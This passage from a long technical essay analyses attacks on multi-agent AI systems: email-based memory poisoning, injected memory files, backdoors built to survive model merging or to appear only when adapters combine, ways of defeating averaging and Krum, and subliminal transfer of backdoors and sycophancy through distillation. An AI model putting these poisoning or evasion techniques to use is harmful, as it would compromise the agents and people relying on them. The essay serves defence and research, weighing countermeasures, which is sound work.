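Another study from July 2026, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a skilled attacker can do much better. The researchers attacked personal agents by email. Simple handwritten attacks never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then had a model they had trained write the emails. In 87.5% of 56 test cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Sonnet 4.6, the agent saved a false memory, didn't tell the user, and later acted on it. Those rates are for scheduled background work, and they fell to 75% and 48.2% when the user had asked the agent to check the inbox.

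The two studies are compatible. The preliminary attempts may have been too simple to succeed, and adding a false fact to a memory may be easier than overwriting an agent's standing instructions.

Planted instructions don't always have a measurable effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) gave coding agents a file that discouraged safety checks in code. Across 36 tasks, the change in the share of secure results ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points. Chance could explain these changes, because each agent did each task only once with each version of the file.

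The agents' final messages are more relevant to a parent. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. Two other models, running in OpenCode, rarely did. In 18 sessions, they called the file an attack in their reasoning, but they mentioned it in only four of the final messages. If these had been child agents, their parents would usually not have learned of their suspicions.

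### A child that returns a number and a child that returns text

Suppose an attacker controls both children of a parent in the migration. One child counts the remaining calls to the old library, and the parent will delete the library if the count is zero. The other explains in its own words why some tests are failing.

**Fixed fields.** The harness can require each report to fit a form. For the count, it accepts one whole number between 0 and 9,999 and rejects everything else. It should reject extra fields too, because *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes an attack that adds fields to a tool's normal output and puts instructions in them. No number in this range can contain a prompt injection. The child can still report 0 when the true count is 37, and the parent will then delete a library that the code needs. To prevent this, the harness should run its own count before any deletion.

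An explanation is harder to fit into a form. The parent could ask for a file name, a line number and one of twenty error types, but it would miss any cause not on the list. Adding a text box for other causes would again let the attacker write instructions.

**Origin labels.** The harness can record which agent wrote a report and what outside material that agent had read. It can then stop the parent from installing software or deleting files based on an untrusted report. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a model may ignore a label or give it the wrong weight, as the orchestrators did in the tests by Mao and colleagues. As with trust labels on inherited memory, much of the tree's work could soon become untrusted. Gadgil and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a similar system for memory files, in which untrusted notes can supply facts but can't override rules.

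**Quarantine.** New memories can first go into a store that no agent loads. The harness accepts a memory only after a test confirms it or a person approves it. Quarantine suits memories better than reports, because a parent often needs a report immediately. If the 84 descendants return three memories each and a person spends a minute on each memory, the review takes 4.2 hours. A model could review them faster but, like the skill scanners, could be fooled.

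**Separating control from data.** CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) prevents untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. Schroeder de Witt describes its three parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules before it runs.

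For the migration, the plan could be to collect both reports, delete the library if an independent count is zero, and save the explanation for a developer. An injection in the explanation couldn't make an agent misuse its tools, because no model with tools would read it. But if the explanation revealed that the new library lacked an essential function, the agents couldn't change the plan themselves. Triedman and colleagues point out that multi-agent systems get much of their value from adapting to what their agents report. CaMeL gives up some of this ability for security.

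Schroeder de Witt reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark with "comparable task performance". That phrase seems generous, given the 67% completion rate mentioned earlier. The loss in performance could be greater in a large tree of agents, where early reports are more likely to make the original plan obsolete.

| Defence | False count of zero | Malicious instruction in the explanation | Main loss of usefulness |
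|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Gets through, unless the harness recounts | Blocked if the form has no free text | Unexpected causes go unreported |
| Origin labels | Can't trigger the deletion by itself | The parent may believe it but can't use restricted tools | Genuine fixes also need approval |
| Quarantine | A recount exposes it before anyone saves it | A reviewer may catch it before it becomes a memory | Delay and reviewers' time |
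| Separate control and data | Can trigger the deletion if the plan allows it without a recount | Can't change the plan | Agents adapt less to what they find |

The company could also avoid many of these reports. The harness can run the tests, list the changed files and count the remaining calls, so the parent doesn't have to rely on the child's account of them. The child would then need to write free text only when something unexpected happened. A person could read that text, or an agent without tools could turn it into a report with fixed fields.

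## Merging model weights when one contributor is malicious

A child agent in the migration can also return adapter weights, which its parent would merge with those of the child's siblings. Nobody can reliably tell what a set of weights will do by looking at it, whereas a person can read a report and the harness can check a number against its own count. Once a parent has merged a malicious contribution, the change affects every later session and every child that runs on the merged model.

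Developers often merge models published by strangers. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 160 merged models made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. The known attacks target this practice, and they would apply equally to agents that merged their weights to pool what they had learned.

### Adding up task vectors

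A merge usually adds each contributor's task vector, the difference between its fine-tuned weights and the base model's, to the base weights:

merged weights = base weights + c₁ × task vector₁ + … + cₙ × task vectorₙ

Each coefficient c sets how much one contribution counts. Suppose a single weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.80 in one fine-tuned model and 0.40 in another. The task vectors at that position are +0.30 and −0.10. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.60. Merging repeats this calculation for billions of weights, with no further training.

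Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method, task arithmetic, in 2022. In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues used it to merge models for six image-recognition tasks, raising average accuracy from 59% for the base model to 77%.

Merge methods differ mainly in how they choose the coefficients and which changes they keep. Simple averaging of n contributors sets every coefficient to 1/n. Standard task arithmetic uses a fixed value, often 0.3, however many contributors there are. TIES-Merging drops the smallest changes and, where contributors push a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. Other methods choose a separate coefficient for each layer of the network.

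### Why a backdoor can survive

Honest contributors don't train against a backdoor, because its trigger never appears in their data. Their task vectors also point in largely unrelated directions. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between task vectors for different image tasks averaged 0.042, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Because the vectors overlap so little, a merged model can keep several skills at once, and a backdoor can survive the merge in the same way, though in weaker form.

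A toy example shows how much this dilution can help. Suppose one contributor's task vector raises the model's response to a trigger by 10, honest contributors' vectors leave it unchanged, and the model misbehaves if the response exceeds 2.

| Contributors | Equal averaging | Equal averaging, with each contribution limited to 4 | Fixed coefficient of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0, misbehaves | 2.0, safe | 3.0, misbehaves |
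| 4 | 2.5, misbehaves | 1.0, safe | 3.0, misbehaves |
| 5 | 2.0, safe | 0.8, safe | 3.0, misbehaves |
| 20 | 0.5, safe | 0.2, safe | 3.0, misbehaves |

Equal averaging fails with four contributors but not with five. With a fixed coefficient, extra contributors don't help, because the merge always adds the malicious task vector at 30% of its full strength.

Equal averaging without a limit is also easy to defeat. An attacker who expects four other contributors can submit a shift of 50 instead of 10, which makes the average 10. With the limit, submitting a larger shift has no extra effect, so the attacker has to control more contributors. If m of n contributors are malicious and each shifts the response by 10, the attack works without the limit when 10m/n is greater than 2, meaning more than a fifth of the contributors are malicious. With the limit, it works only when 4m/n is greater than 2,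 meaning more than half are malicious.

The limit also restricts honest contributors, cutting an improvement of 9 in a useful skill to 4. Dilution has the same drawback. If every parent in the migration averaged the weights of its four children, each contribution from the bottom, whether a backdoor or a useful skill, would reach the top at 1/64 of its strength.

Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly. The response to a trigger isn't proportional to the coefficient, because each layer of the network transforms the output of the one before. A backdoor at 30% strength may therefore stop working or work as well as ever, depending on how the attacker made it. A company also can't measure the response to a trigger it doesn't know about. It can only limit the overall size of a task vector, and a small change to the right weights may still have a large effect.

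### BadMerging

Older backdoors mostly stop working after merging. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them on merges of six versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels. One of the six versions came from a malicious contributor. An attack succeeded if adding a small patch to an image made the merged model give the attacker's chosen label. The researchers also tested BadMerging, which they describe as the first backdoor attack designed for merging. Its attacker doesn't know the other contributors' tasks, the merge method or the merging coefficients.

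| Attack | Success before merging | Success after merging, across five merge methods |
|---|---|---|
| Four older backdoors | 89–100% | 0–28% |
| BadMerging, against the attacker's own task | 100% | 97–100% |
| BadMerging, against another contributor's task | Doesn't apply | 89–100% |

The last row is the most worrying for a network of agents, because one contributor can corrupt a skill that came from another. In one test, the malicious contributor supplied a model for recognising everyday objects, and an honest one supplied a model for recognising traffic signs. The patch made the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs in 93% to 99% of cases. The attacker needed only five example images of the target label.

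BadMerging works because its trigger patch exploits a weakness already in the public base model, and the malicious weights strengthen the effect. The patch therefore works to some degree even when the merge gives the malicious contribution a very small coefficient. Either part alone is much weaker. Against the attacker's own task, the trigger patch without malicious weights succeeded 11% to 52% of the time, and the malicious weights with an ordinary patch succeeded at most 22% of the time.

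Checking contributors can't fully prevent this attack. In one test against another contributor's task, the patch fooled the merged model 48% of the time even though nobody had contributed a backdoor. A company that rejected every malicious contribution would still be vulnerable, because anyone can study the public base model.

Adding contributors helped only slightly. BadMerging's success rate against the attacker's own task fell from 100% with two tasks to 93% with eight under task arithmetic, which uses a fixed coefficient. The researchers also averaged several models for the same task, with coefficients that shrank as the number of models grew. The success rates of older attacks soon dropped to almost zero, but BadMerging's stayed above 90%. The merged model's normal accuracy changed by no more than about 0.2 percentage points in the main tests, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect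 the attack.

### RogueMerge and shared adapters

These results come from image models that choose from a list of labels. Merging might break a backdoor more easily in a language model, which writes one token at a time, because a small disturbance early in its answer can change everything after it. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, describes a way around this. During training, the method simulates merges that would weaken the attack and adjusts the malicious weights until the attack survives them.

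In the main tests, the researchers merged four versions of Llama-3-8B that they had fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics, several languages and medicine. The malicious contributor supplied the instruction-following model. For tests of harmful requests, the researchers added a fifth model that they had trained for safety. The table gives success rates averaged over four merge methods, first on prompts like those the attacker had trained on, then on other kinds.

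| What the attacker wants | Clean merge, similar prompts | RogueMerge, similar prompts | Clean merge, other prompts | RogueMerge, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer whenever a trigger word appears | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to get past safety training | 2% | 77% | 27% | 68% |
| The text of the system prompt | 8% | 78% | 8% | 79% |
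| Obedience to prompt injections | 30% | 48% | 35% | 47% |

The increase in the last row is small, but it matters most to a network of agents. If the company deployed such a model to its agents, one malicious contribution would make all of them easier to take over with ordinary prompt injections. The figures probably understate the effect, because an attack counted as successful only if the model also carried out the injected task correctly, and a model of this size often makes mistakes.

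RogueMerge's success depended on the merge method. On jailbreak prompts like those in training, it succeeded 92% of the time with TIES-Merging but 54% with DELLA, which randomly drops some of the weight changes and is more likely to keep the larger ones. Adding contributors also weakened the attack. Its overall success rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 88% to 64% as the number of merged tasks rose to five.

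The RogueMerge paper's results don't fully support its claim that older backdoor attacks fall to low success rates after merging. LoBAM, an attack designed for image models, produced the attacker's answer 74% of the time on other kinds of prompts when the models were merged with DELLA. An attacker may therefore not need RogueMerge's more elaborate training.

The malicious contribution also made the merged model better at its normal tasks. With task arithmetic, the clean merge averaged 123% of the base model's score, and the merge with RogueMerge's backdoor averaged 132%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to clean examples they included in the simulated merges. A company that chose contributors by their test scores would tend to choose the malicious one.

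Developers often share adapters instead of whole models. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores a change to a large matrix of weights as the product of two much smaller matrices. LoRATK, an attack that Liu, Zhong and colleagues first described in 2024, exploits how easily adapters can be merged. The attacker trains a single adapter with a backdoor and merges it into many useful adapters published by other people, without retraining them. The attacker then shares the merged adapters, which keep both their original skills and the backdoor.

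Here the attacker does the merging, so a user who installs just one adapter is still at risk. This would also make an attack on the migration much easier, because a compromised child wouldn't have to train the backdoor itself. It could download one, add it to the adapter it had honestly produced, and return the sum to its parent with a valid signature.

### Parts that are safe until someone combines them

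In some attacks, each model or adapter looks safe when tested alone, and the harm appears only after they are merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanMerge, which makes small changes to two models. Each change is meant to leave its own model's safety training intact, but the two changes combine in the merge to remove it. The merged model then answers harmful requests without needing a trigger.

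The researchers tested it on pairs of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Merges of the altered models gave harmful answers to between 72% and 85% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, compared with 2% to 24% for merges of the original models.

Li and colleagues say that the altered models stay about as safe as the originals when used alone, but this is true only for Mistral. One altered Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 26% of the requests, up from 3%, and one altered Llama 3 model went from 1% to 23%. A company that compared them with the originals would notice the difference. The high success rates after merging also somewhat overstate how well the attack works because, where the researchers didn't fix the merge settings, they searched for those that produced the most harmful answers.

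*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) hides the effect much better. For each of Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, Ding trained one adapter to write in a Shakespearean style and another to solve mathematical problems. Each adapter improved its model at the advertised task. With either adapter alone, no model gave a harmful answer to the AdvBench test prompts. With both, the models gave harmful answers to 98% to 100% of the prompts according to one automated judge, and 80% to 91% according to a stricter one.

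Ding had trained the adapters on other prompts from AdvBench, which probably raised these figures. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful prompts, the stricter judge found that the model gave harmful answers to 48% to 69% of prompts with both adapters and at most 12% with one or neither. The effect also depended on the particular pair, since combining either adapter with a benign coding adapter left the model about as safe as with the coding adapter alone, or safer.

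TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA require the attacker to get two contributions into the same merge. This may be difficult on a public website, although an attacker could advertise two adapters as a set. It would be easier in the migration, where one prompt injection might compromise several siblings before their parent merges their weights.

Chen and colleagues describe a merging-conditional backdoor that needs only one malicious model. Alone, that model refuses harmful requests even when the trigger is present. After someone merges it with other models, the trigger makes the merged model comply. An earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, had a similar effect but required the attacker to control all the models in the merge.

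The attacker places the malicious model just inside the boundary of safe behaviour, so that merging pushes it across. Chen and colleagues prove that such a position exists, but their proof assumes that at least one possible merge would push a model across the boundary, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It is harder to make the backdoor appear when the attacker doesn't know the other models. Their method, SMOKE, addresses this by simulating merges, much as RogueMerge does. They report that SMOKE works across several models and merge methods and evades existing backdoor detectors.

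### Testing before and after the merge

The attacks differ in which tests can reveal them. In the table, an ordinary test means a set of normal tasks and harmful requests that doesn't contain the attacker's trigger.

| Attack | Malicious contributions | Ordinary test of each part | Ordinary test of the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 1 | Misses it | Misses it |
| RogueMerge's jailbreak attack | 1 | Can find it if the test includes jailbreak prompts | Can find it in the same way |
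| TrojanMerge | 2 | Can find it in the altered Llama models | Finds it |
| Colluding LoRA | 2 | Misses it | Finds it |
| Merging-conditional backdoor | 1 | Misses it, and would do so even with the trigger | Misses it |

Testing the merged model is therefore essential, even if every contribution has passed its own tests. This is much easier for the company than for a website that shares adapters, because the company only has to test the combinations it intends to run. Ding points out that a site with 10,000 adapters can't test every combination, since there are about 50 million pairs alone.

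If the merged model fails a test, the company can rebuild it several times, leaving out a different contributor each time. With Colluding LoRA, the harmful answers should disappear when either malicious adapter is missing, which would identify both. In the migration, 21 agents have children, so there would be 21 merges to test. Leaving out each child once would add 84 more. That is practical if the tests are automatic and each takes minutes. The company should also test the merges higher up the tree, because two colluding adapters from different branches would first be combined there.

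Backdoors with triggers are harder to detect. A test can reveal one only if its prompts contain the trigger or something close to it, and an attacker can choose a phrase that no tester would think of. Testing a contribution with jailbreak prompts would expose the basic form of RogueMerge's jailbreak attack, as the researchers concede, but the attacker could make the harmful behaviour depend on a trigger too.

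### Scanning adapters for backdoors

A scanner can look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a prompt-injection detector. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples, which made up about 4% of the training data. The resulting adapter still classified about 95% of ordinary prompts correctly, but it labelled every injection as harmless when the prompt began with the trigger.

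The trigger was a reference to one internet standard, an RFC. The backdoor also activated on 96% of prompts that cited other RFCs, but on only 17% of those that cited other kinds of standards, such as ISO. This makes it easier to find than a backdoor triggered only by an exact phrase, but a tester still has to try the right kind of phrase.

Lelle's behavioural scanner adds phrases to the start of prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers. Lelle scored it by AUC, which is 1 if the scanner ranks every backdoored adapter as more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The AUC was 1 when some of the phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did. Even then, the scanner could catch 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without flagging any clean ones. These results come from only 34 adapters, so the rate of false alarms on a large public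 site could be quite different. One of the scanner's two measures also failed completely on a longer trigger made of common words when none of the phrases resembled it.

Another scanner examined the weights without running the model. It scored 1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one, because random differences between training runs hid the signs of the backdoor. When Ding tried a different check on the weights of the colluding adapters, most of their scores fell between those of a harmless adapter and a harmful one, with no clear gap that would let a company separate them.

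Lelle's backdoors came from simple data poisoning and were not designed to evade a scanner. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could train an adapter to pass it. The scanner also examines one adapter at a time, so it can't detect harm that appears only when two adapters are combined.

### Removing the harmful part

A company could also try to remove a backdoor with the same kind of weight arithmetic that introduced it. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Adding this vector to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the backdoor.

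If the company knew the backdoor vector, it would already have a clean model to use instead. Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose that the defender train a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtract its vector from the merged model. They found that the vectors of different backdoors in image models often point in similar directions, so subtracting a known one can also weaken an unknown backdoor.

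This defence assumes that the unknown backdoor resembles the white-square one, although they call it "assumption-free". In their experiments, one backdoor strengthened another most when the two differed only in the patch's position or in the randomness of training. The effect was weaker when the backdoors had different target labels or tasks. The evidence also comes from image models, and a white-square backdoor probably has little in common with one that makes a language model answer harmful requests.

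Another approach is to find the suspicious weights and restore their original values from the base model. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two masks, which list the weights to reset. One mask covers weights where the tasks interfere with each other. The other covers weights that respond strongly to small artificial disturbances in the input, because backdoors tend to create this sensitivity. Resetting too many weights would erase useful skills, so the method adjusts the two masks in turn to balance safety against accuracy.

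The masks reduced the attack's success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with other merge methods, and lowered accuracy by about 1%. When the researchers merged two backdoored image models with four clean ones, the best existing merge method left the attack's success rate above 70% on the two backdoored tasks, so a ten-point reduction would still leave a usable backdoor. The trigger also began to work on some of the clean contributors' tasks. The experiments used an older kind of backdoor, so they don't show how well the masks would work against an attack built to survive merging.

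Zhang and colleagues tested several general defences against RogueMerge. Norm clipping, which shrinks any task vector longer than a chosen length, is the closest to the limit of 4 in the toy example. A moderate limit cut the backdoor's success rate to about 40% but reduced the merged model's usefulness by about 10%. A limit strict enough to remove the backdoor reduced usefulness by about 20%. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks that revealed the system prompt or increased obedience to prompt injections, probably because they don't need large changes to the weights.

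Further training did little better. Fine-tuning the malicious model on clean data before the merge reduced the success rate of jailbreak prompts only from 70% to 58%. Distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a clean one, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 60% but didn't work against the other three attacks. Li and colleagues similarly found, in a broader survey of fine-tuning security, that defences designed for one stage of a model's development, such as the period before fine-tuning, rarely stopped attacks made at another stage.

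### Robust averaging

Federated learning faced the problem of malicious contributors before model merging became common. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server, which averages them. A single device can shift an ordinary average by any amount if it sends a large enough update, so researchers have developed averages that ignore outliers.

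The simplest method takes the median of the updates separately for each weight. Suppose five contributors would shift the response in the toy example by 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The mean is 2, but the median is 0 and stays there however large the last number becomes. The attacker has to control three of the five contributors to change the median.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. To tolerate f malicious contributors, it needs n to be at least 2f + 3. It gives each update a score:

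score = sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

Krum then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. If honest contributors are training on similar data, their updates lie close together, so an update far from the group gets a high score and is discarded. An attacker can still submit a malicious update close to the honest ones, but staying close limits how much harm the update can do in one round.

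Krum needs at least five contributors to tolerate a single malicious one, but each parent in the migration has only four children. If the top agent instead collected the weights of all 84 descendants at once, Krum could in theory tolerate 40 malicious contributors.

However, both methods depend on honest contributors learning similar things. Suppose five children learn five different skills, and each skill depends on a different group of weights. For each group, one child proposes a change and the other four propose none, so the median change is zero and the merged model learns none of the skills. The median would also remove an attacker's backdoor, but only because it discards any change that just one child proposes, including every specialised skill.

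Krum does even worse here, because it keeps only one of the five skills and may choose the attacker's update. Suppose there are seven contributors, two of them malicious, so that n = 2f + 3 exactly. Each update has length 1, and the honest ones are at right angles to each other because they concern unrelated tasks. The squared distance between any two of them is then 2. The two malicious contributors submit identical updates, which are also at right angles to the honest ones. Krum compares each update with its three nearest neighbours:

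| Update | Squared distances to the three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2, 2 and 2 | 6 |
| Malicious | 0, 2 and 2 | 4 |

Krum chooses a malicious update and uses it at full strength. Averaging all seven updates would have reduced the combined effect of the two malicious ones to two sevenths of that strength. This doesn't contradict Krum's mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the honest updates are all noisy estimates of the same correct update.

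Measurements suggest that real task vectors can resemble this example. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between task vectors for different image tasks, which means the vectors are nearly at right angles. Pawlak and colleagues report similarities of about 0.55 for models trained separately on the same task. Robust averaging should therefore work better if all 84 descendants learn the same skill, such as how to call the new library, than if each specializes in its own folder.

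Merging with the median or Krum would still fail if the attacker controlled most of the contributors, which is more likely when the contributors are copies of the same agent, because copies tend to fail together. If one prompt injection took over 50 of 84 contributors, the attacker would control the median, and Krum would treat the 50 similar malicious updates as the normal group.

The company could instead group contributors by what they have in common and count each group once. If 50 children read the same bug report, the merge could treat the average of their weights as a single contribution, so an injection in the report would get one vote instead of 50. The company would need a record of what each child read before it produced its weights, and the method would also reduce the influence of honest children that happened to read the same page.

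For most of the migration, merging weights probably isn't worth the risk. The children can return what they have learned as code and written notes, which people and ordinary software can check. If the company wants adapters, it could store each one separately and load only the one needed for the current task. An adapter with its own backdoor would still be dangerous, but adapters that are harmful only in combination would never run together, and the company could later remove one without rebuilding the others.

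## Training a parent on the outputs of its copies

A parent can also learn from its children by training on their outputs instead of merging their weights. This is called distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. In the migration, the company could fine-tune the top agent's model, as the student, on the code, answers and reports of all 84 descendants.

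People and software can read the training data used in distillation and remove anything harmful, so it seems safer than merging. But this filtering can miss traits that a teacher passes on through data that have nothing to do with them, which researchers call subliminal learning.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

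1. The researchers give a model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They delete every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask this copy what its favourite animal is.

The copy often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Liu, Dong and colleagues later ran a similar test on the same Qwen model in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). Training on the numbers raised its preference for owls from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, though results varied widely between runs. When they used a malicious teacher instead, 29.5% of the student's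 answers were malicious, compared with none before training.

Transfer largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. For example, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. The student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step can't move it away from the trait.

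For example, suppose a teacher and a student model each have only two weights, a and b, which start at 0. The strength of the trait is a, and the model outputs the number a + b. Training the teacher on the trait raises its a to 0.2, so it now outputs 0.2 while the student still outputs 0. Training the student to output 0.2 raises its a and b equally, because they contribute equally to the error, until each is 0.1. The student's trait is then half as strong as the teacher's, although the student was trained only on the teacher's output.

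If the student is instead a different model, one that outputs b − a, training it to output 0.2 raises b to 0.1 and lowers a to −0.1, which moves the student away from the trait.

When the teacher and student start from the same point, the overlap between their training steps is a sum of squares, one for each output that the teacher's training changed. It can't be negative, but it can be zero. For example, if the number depended only on b, the student would learn nothing about the trait. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. It also covers only a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

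Copies of one parent meet the shared-origin condition exactly. However, the theorem assumes the teacher's weights have changed, and a prompt injection changes only a child's context. The experiments are better evidence about prompt injection, because most of them created the teacher with a system prompt.

### Capabilities, backdoors and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) reported that traits more complicated than a preference for owls can also transfer. In its tests on several Qwen models, the teacher and student shared a base model in every successful transfer.

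Some of their students learned from the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text. To write each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A student trained to match the probabilities gets much more information about the teacher than one trained only on the chosen tokens.

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
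|---|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the outputs of a small random neural network | Probabilities for 250,000 word lists and 10,000 ordinary answers | 0.92 of the variation explained | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| To count letters | The text of 11,000 ordinary answers | 95.2% correct | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| To answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | Probabilities for about 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% in French | 23.5% | 0% with male names |
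| To cheat at chess | Probabilities for 100,000 number sequences | Nearly always cheats | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French result is a backdoor, and the students acquired it without seeing a name or a word of French. It also worked 20.2% of the time on female names the teacher hadn't trained on. The three students answered in French between 15.0% and 38.8% of the time. The researchers kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which probably strengthened the effect.

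Students that saw only text did much worse on the new skills. On the neural-network task, such a student learned to answer with four numbers but couldn't predict their values. The backdoor did transfer through text, but the student first answered in French only after about 3.4 million number sequences. Its rate of French answers to prompts with female names peaked at 17.0% and was 8.5% at the end of training. This student also had a different kind of teacher, so the comparison isn't exact.

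Letter counting transferred through text more easily, perhaps because the model could already do it a little. Split among 84 descendants, 11,000 answers would be about 131 each, which is plausible for a large migration, while 3.4 million sequences would be about 40,000 each. So ordinary text from the children seems more likely to strengthen a tendency the parent already has than to give it a new backdoor. A company that trains a parent on its children's probabilities should worry more about both risks.

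Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof, and some of their settings were unusual. The letter-counting student reached 59.8% only when both models' adapters changed just the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, and it reached 44.1% when they changed all the linear layers. The cheating result is more worrying because its setup was closer to the original experiment. Students of ordinary or randomly altered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself cause cheating.

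### How much contaminated data it takes

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) looked for the amount of data needed to pass sycophancy from one copy of a model to another. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small older model, to agree with users' false statements, and another to correct them. They then trained the second copy on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences from the first. With about 250 sequences, the second copy was sycophantic in about 94% of tests, a rise of more than 50 percentage points. It also got worse on other measures, such as truthfulness, as the amount of data grew.

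The paper calls this a sharp phase transition, but its experiments included nothing between 100 and 250 sequences, so they can't show exactly where or how suddenly the change occurs. The judge was a small model that measures how similar two sentences are, which is a crude way to detect sycophancy.

The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how much data would corrupt a modern agent. The animal experiments typically used 10,000 examples, and the text-only backdoor needed millions. The amount needed depends on the trait, the model and the training method.

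### When the effect fails

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a "LoRA artifact". The effect depended on the adapter's rank, which sets the size of LoRA's two small matrices. Preferences transferred best at middling ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the original GPT results also depended on LoRA.

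This doesn't help the migration much if the parent learns through adapter weights, since those are usually LoRA adapters.

The system prompt also mattered. The table shows how often a Qwen student mentioned wolves when asked for its favourite animal. All the students learned at rank 8 from a teacher that favoured wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
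|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is fragile holds for a student whose prompt changes after training. But an agent's harness may load the same standing instructions in both training and use, which would keep the context matched, as in the 97.9% result.

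Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activity. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, its students picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed over half of the effect.

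This also helps explain why the base model matters, because different models represent the same concept with different vectors. The vector that makes one model express a love of cats also affects which numbers it generates, but in a pattern that has little connection to another model's vector for cats. The transfer also needed an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Such methods are common, so this condition offers little protection.

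Steering vectors don't seem to explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues found that the best single vector matched their student on the neural-network task on whole-number inputs like those in the teacher's training. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's score fell from 0.39 to 0.11, but the student's fell only from 0.38 to 0.29.

Liu and colleagues studied how the signal builds up. They measure how much more likely a response is with the biased prompt than with neutral ones, and prove that this preference gap is never negative on average for the biased teacher's own responses. Suppose a neutral model writes 7 and 3 equally often, while the biased teacher writes 7 60% of the time. Measured as a difference in log probability, the gap is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for each 7 and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for each 3. The average is

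0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02

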